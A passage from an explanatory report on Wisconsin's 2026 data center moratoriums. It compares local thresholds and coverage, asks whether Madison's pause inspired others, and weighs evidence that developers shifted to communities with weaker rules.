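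Annexation also weakens county moratoriums. If a village annexes farmland in a neighboring town where the county has paused permits, the village's zoning applies and the county's pause no longer does. Dane County's moratorium would not have prevented DeForest from annexing the QTS site, so keeping a large campus out of Vienna would still have depended on the village board.

### How pauses spread after Madison's

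Many Wisconsin communities adopted moratoriums in the months after Madison's vote. Boardman Clark's *Wisconsin’s Local Government Response to Hyper Scale Data Centers* (2026) listed eight counties with pauses of six to 18 months. At least 10 counties had acted by late August, including Manitowoc County, which was not on that list, and La Crosse County, which appeared only on a list in The Business News. The table compares Madison's pause with six others.

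| Place | Approved in 2026 | Length | Data centers covered | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madison | January 13 | 12 months | Over 10,000 sq ft, as a principal use | City |
| Manitowoc County | April 28 | 18 months | Over one petabyte of data | Reportedly three towns |
| Dane County | June 4 | 18 months | At least 5,000 servers and 10,000 sq ft | Towns under county zoning |
| Ashwaubenon | Summer | 12 months | At least 100,000 sq ft or 20 megawatts | Village |
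| Hobart | July 7 | 12 months, with a possible 6 more | Any size, as a principal use | Village |
| Sheboygan | Mid-July | 12 months, with a possible 6 more | At least 10,000 sq ft, as a principal use | City |
| Milwaukee | October 13 | 12 months, with a possible 6 more | Any size, as a principal use | City |

Two entries are less certain than the rest. Sheboygan's threshold comes from the version alders introduced in May. NBC 26 (2026) reported that Ashwaubenon's Plan Commission endorsed the pause 7 to 0 on June 2, and on August 24 The Business News listed it among the approved moratoriums.

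A county's pause may not cover the whole county. The Daily Reporter quoted a Brown County supervisor who said Manitowoc County's pause applied to only three towns. Winnebago County's covers four, according to WHBY. Brown County has no zoning authority, and several of its communities acted on their own, including Ashwaubenon, Hobart, Bellevue and the town of New Denmark.

Dane County plans to use its pause for research and new zoning rules. Its Advisory Committee on Data Centers, which has 13 members according to Boardman Clark, first met in February. Isthmus reported that board chair Patrick Miles expected the committee to finish in May 2027. The county board would then have until December to change its zoning.

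Milwaukee's moratorium, unlike Madison's, covers small data centers. Planning manager Tanya Fonseca doubted that Milwaukee had enough land for a hyperscale campus, so the pause mainly affects smaller urban projects.

Most of these moratoriums were precautionary. Boardman Clark found that many communities had no active proposal when they acted. Hobart's planning director wrote in the village's *Planning and Zoning Commission Agenda* (2026) that the village knew of no concrete interest, only "anecdotal evidence" that someone might be asking about land. The number of moratoriums is therefore a poor measure of how many projects they stopped.

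### Which projects each threshold catches

A second data center planned for Beaver Dam shows why thresholds matter. The developer Oppidan plans a 90,000-square-foot "edge" data center, a smaller type placed near its users. Daily Dodge's *Beaver Dam Common Council Approves Second Data Center* reported that the council voted 11 to 3 to sell Oppidan about 14 acres. The Daily Reporter put the data center's expected peak demand at less than 20 megawatts.

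If Oppidan had proposed the same building in Madison or Sheboygan, the city's moratorium would have blocked it, because the building is about nine times the size threshold. It could have gone ahead in Ashwaubenon, because it falls just short of both of the village's limits.

| Project | 10,000 sq ft | 100,000 sq ft or 20 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Office data center, 8,000 sq ft and 2 megawatts (hypothetical) | Not covered | Not covered |
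| Oppidan, 90,000 sq ft and under 20 megawatts | Covered | Not covered |
| Dense AI data center, 60,000 sq ft and 25 megawatts (hypothetical) | Covered | Covered |
| Meta, over 700,000 sq ft and up to 220 megawatts | Covered | Covered |

The figure for Meta comes from WisPolitics' *New details revealed for Meta’s Beaver Dam data center* (2026), which cites newly unredacted parts of the company's proposed contract with Alliant. A local official had put the figure at around 100 megawatts. Both figures are far above Ashwaubenon's threshold.

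The Village of Ashwaubenon set high limits to exempt the data centers that hospitals, banks and other businesses use. Its ordinance describes these as often smaller than 10,000 square feet, or up to about 25,000. The limits also exempt larger buildings in a wide range of sizes, including Oppidan's.

A low threshold catches those buildings but delays more ordinary business projects. It also makes evasion harder. At a meeting in Sheboygan, a speaker warned that a company could split a project or spread it over several parcels, according to FOX6 News. The City of Sheboygan's draft allowed this because it added up floor area only within a single parcel, but a company would have needed at least 10 parcels to divide a 90,000-square-foot project into exempt pieces. Ashwaubenon's ordinance adds up all the buildings on a campus, which protects against the same tactic at a larger scale.

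### Wausau's rules without a pause

Wausau went straight to permanent rules. In *Wausau Plan Commission Approves Data Center Ordinance*, Leischner (2026) reported in June that the proposal would allow data centers only in medium and heavy industrial areas and require a conditional use permit for each. Leischner wrote in the first sentence that the City Council had approved it, but the council was not due to consider it until July 14.

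Wausau Mayor Doug Diny wanted rules in place before a developer arrived, the same reason other cities gave for a pause. Wausau wrote its rules without pausing applications, so developers could still apply under the old code until the new one took effect. That risk was smaller if the city had few suitable sites, and Diny said it had few lots of 10 acres or more outside its industrial park.

The permit may give Wausau less control than Diny expects. He said it would let the city regulate water and power use, but Madison says no Wisconsin municipality can do that. Wausau would also have to grant the permit to any applicant that met its conditions.

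### Did Madison cause the spread?

Madison was the first Wisconsin community known to adopt such a pause, though Isthmus noted that smaller places elsewhere in the country had already done so. Later Wisconsin measures fall into two groups with similar wording, but only one group resembles Madison's measure.

The other group began with Manitowoc County's ordinance. The towns of Mishicot, Two Rivers and Two Creeks asked for it after the developer Cloverleaf and another company offered to buy farms in Mishicot, WTAQ reported. Ashwaubenon's ordinance uses nearly the same wording as the county's.

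Dane County also followed Manitowoc's wording. Miles had wanted a countywide pause since around the time of the QTS proposal, before Madison's mayor introduced hers, so the county would probably have acted even if Madison had not.

Sheboygan's measure is the most likely to have been directly influenced by Madison's. The draft shared Madison's size threshold and exemption, and applied to data centers as a "principal and primary use," the phrase the City of Madison had used in January. Alderman Alanza Grawien told The Business News that efforts in Dane County had inspired the measure. But Sheboygan alders introduced it on May 4, 18 days before Miles introduced the county's resolution, so Grawien may have meant Madison, which is in Dane County, or the county's advisory committee.

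Hobart's pause ends after 12 months or when "an amendment to this chapter related to Data Centers" takes effect, whichever comes first. Madison's pause has nearly the same clause. The two communities could have used a common template, and neither Sheboygan's draft nor Hobart's ordinance mentions Madison. Sheboygan likely copied Madison and Hobart may have, but the texts alone can't prove it.

Other communities had strong local reasons to act. Grawien said the size of the Port Washington campus, less than 30 miles away, "made a lot of us very nervous." Jannene (2026), in *Milwaukee’s Data Center Moratorium Takes Key Step Forward*, reports that lead sponsor Marina Dimitrijevic said Milwaukee was joining others across Wisconsin and the country. Madison's example probably made a pause easier to propose, but nearby projects and land offers explain much of the spread of pauses.

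### Have developers moved to places with weaker rules?

The closest thing to a documented case of a project moving in Wisconsin is south of Green Bay. WHBY reported that stories had surfaced of Wrightstown village officials talking with a data center developer after a project in nearby Greenleaf fell through. NBC 26 identified Cloverleaf as the company in talks with Wrightstown and said the talks had begun by January 2026. If the same developer was behind both projects, opposition in Greenleaf may have pushed it toward Wrightstown.

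Wrightstown then resisted too. Its board paused data center planning in June and adopted a one-year moratorium in July. In August, according to The Business News, residents voted against having the village support or help build infrastructure for large data centers. Wrightstown is the clearest Wisconsin case of a local pause interrupting talks with a known developer, but it doesn't show that the developer found a more welcoming site.

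The QTS case is weaker evidence of a move. Particle.news' *QTS Ends $12 Billion DeForest Data Center Bid*, a news aggregator's summary, says Alliant would help the company look at other sites in Wisconsin and Iowa. QTS is building a very large campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. But Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) projects that the campus's computers will have 1,133 megawatts of power by late 2027, and a project that far along was almost certainly in planning before DeForest turned QTS down. It would count as a replacement only if QTS added capacity there because it lost the Wisconsin site.

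Announcement dates can also make it look as if a project moved when the second site was already under discussion. Officials in the town of Beloit signed a nondisclosure agreement in February 2025, well before Menomonie's mayor halted Balloonist's project. Residents learned of the Meta-linked proposal in Beloit in March 2026, a few months after the halt. Because Balloonist had also represented Meta in Beaver Dam, the Beloit proposal could look like a substitute for the Menomonie one. Developers often pursue several sites at once, as Cloverleaf did when it approached landowners in Mishicot while talking with Wrightstown and showing interest in Madison.

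The claim that developers seek out towns without zoning has even less support. Boardman Clark has heard that such towns attract developers, but only secondhand. Vernon Reporter wrote that a developer could "theoretically" buy farmland in Vernon County, which has no countywide zoning, and build with little local oversight. The county's zoning administrator has drafted a temporary ordinance for towns to adopt.

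So far, however, most developers seem to have preferred a willing city or village to a town with fewer rules. Microsoft is building in a village, and Vantage and Meta are building on land that cities annexed from towns. The plans for DeForest and Menomonie also depended on annexation. All five municipalities had zoning, but they could offer utilities and other public services. Developers' preference could change if dry cooling reduces their need for city water, or if more cities and villages refuse them.

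### What data would show displacement

The best evidence would come from developers' requests to utilities for large amounts of power. If a company withdrew a 500-megawatt request in one village after a moratorium, then filed a similar request two months later in a town it had never contacted, that would be strong evidence that the project had moved, especially if both sites were for the same customer. Utilities could publish the dates, sizes and general locations of requests without naming the companies.

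Researchers would also need to compare communities that adopted pauses with similar ones that did not, preferably near the same high-voltage lines. If developers' inquiries fell in communities with pauses and rose in the others, projects were probably moving. If inquiries fell in both, rising costs or a shortage of power might be the reason. Because some communities adopt pauses when developers start making offers, researchers would have to count inquiries both before and after the vote.

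The state's public annexation database listed Beaver Dam's 834-acre petition months before residents heard about the data center. The database can't identify every project, because farmland is also annexed for subdivisions and factories, and it misses sites that stay in towns. But unusually large petitions near transmission lines would give researchers and residents an early sign of where developers plan to build.
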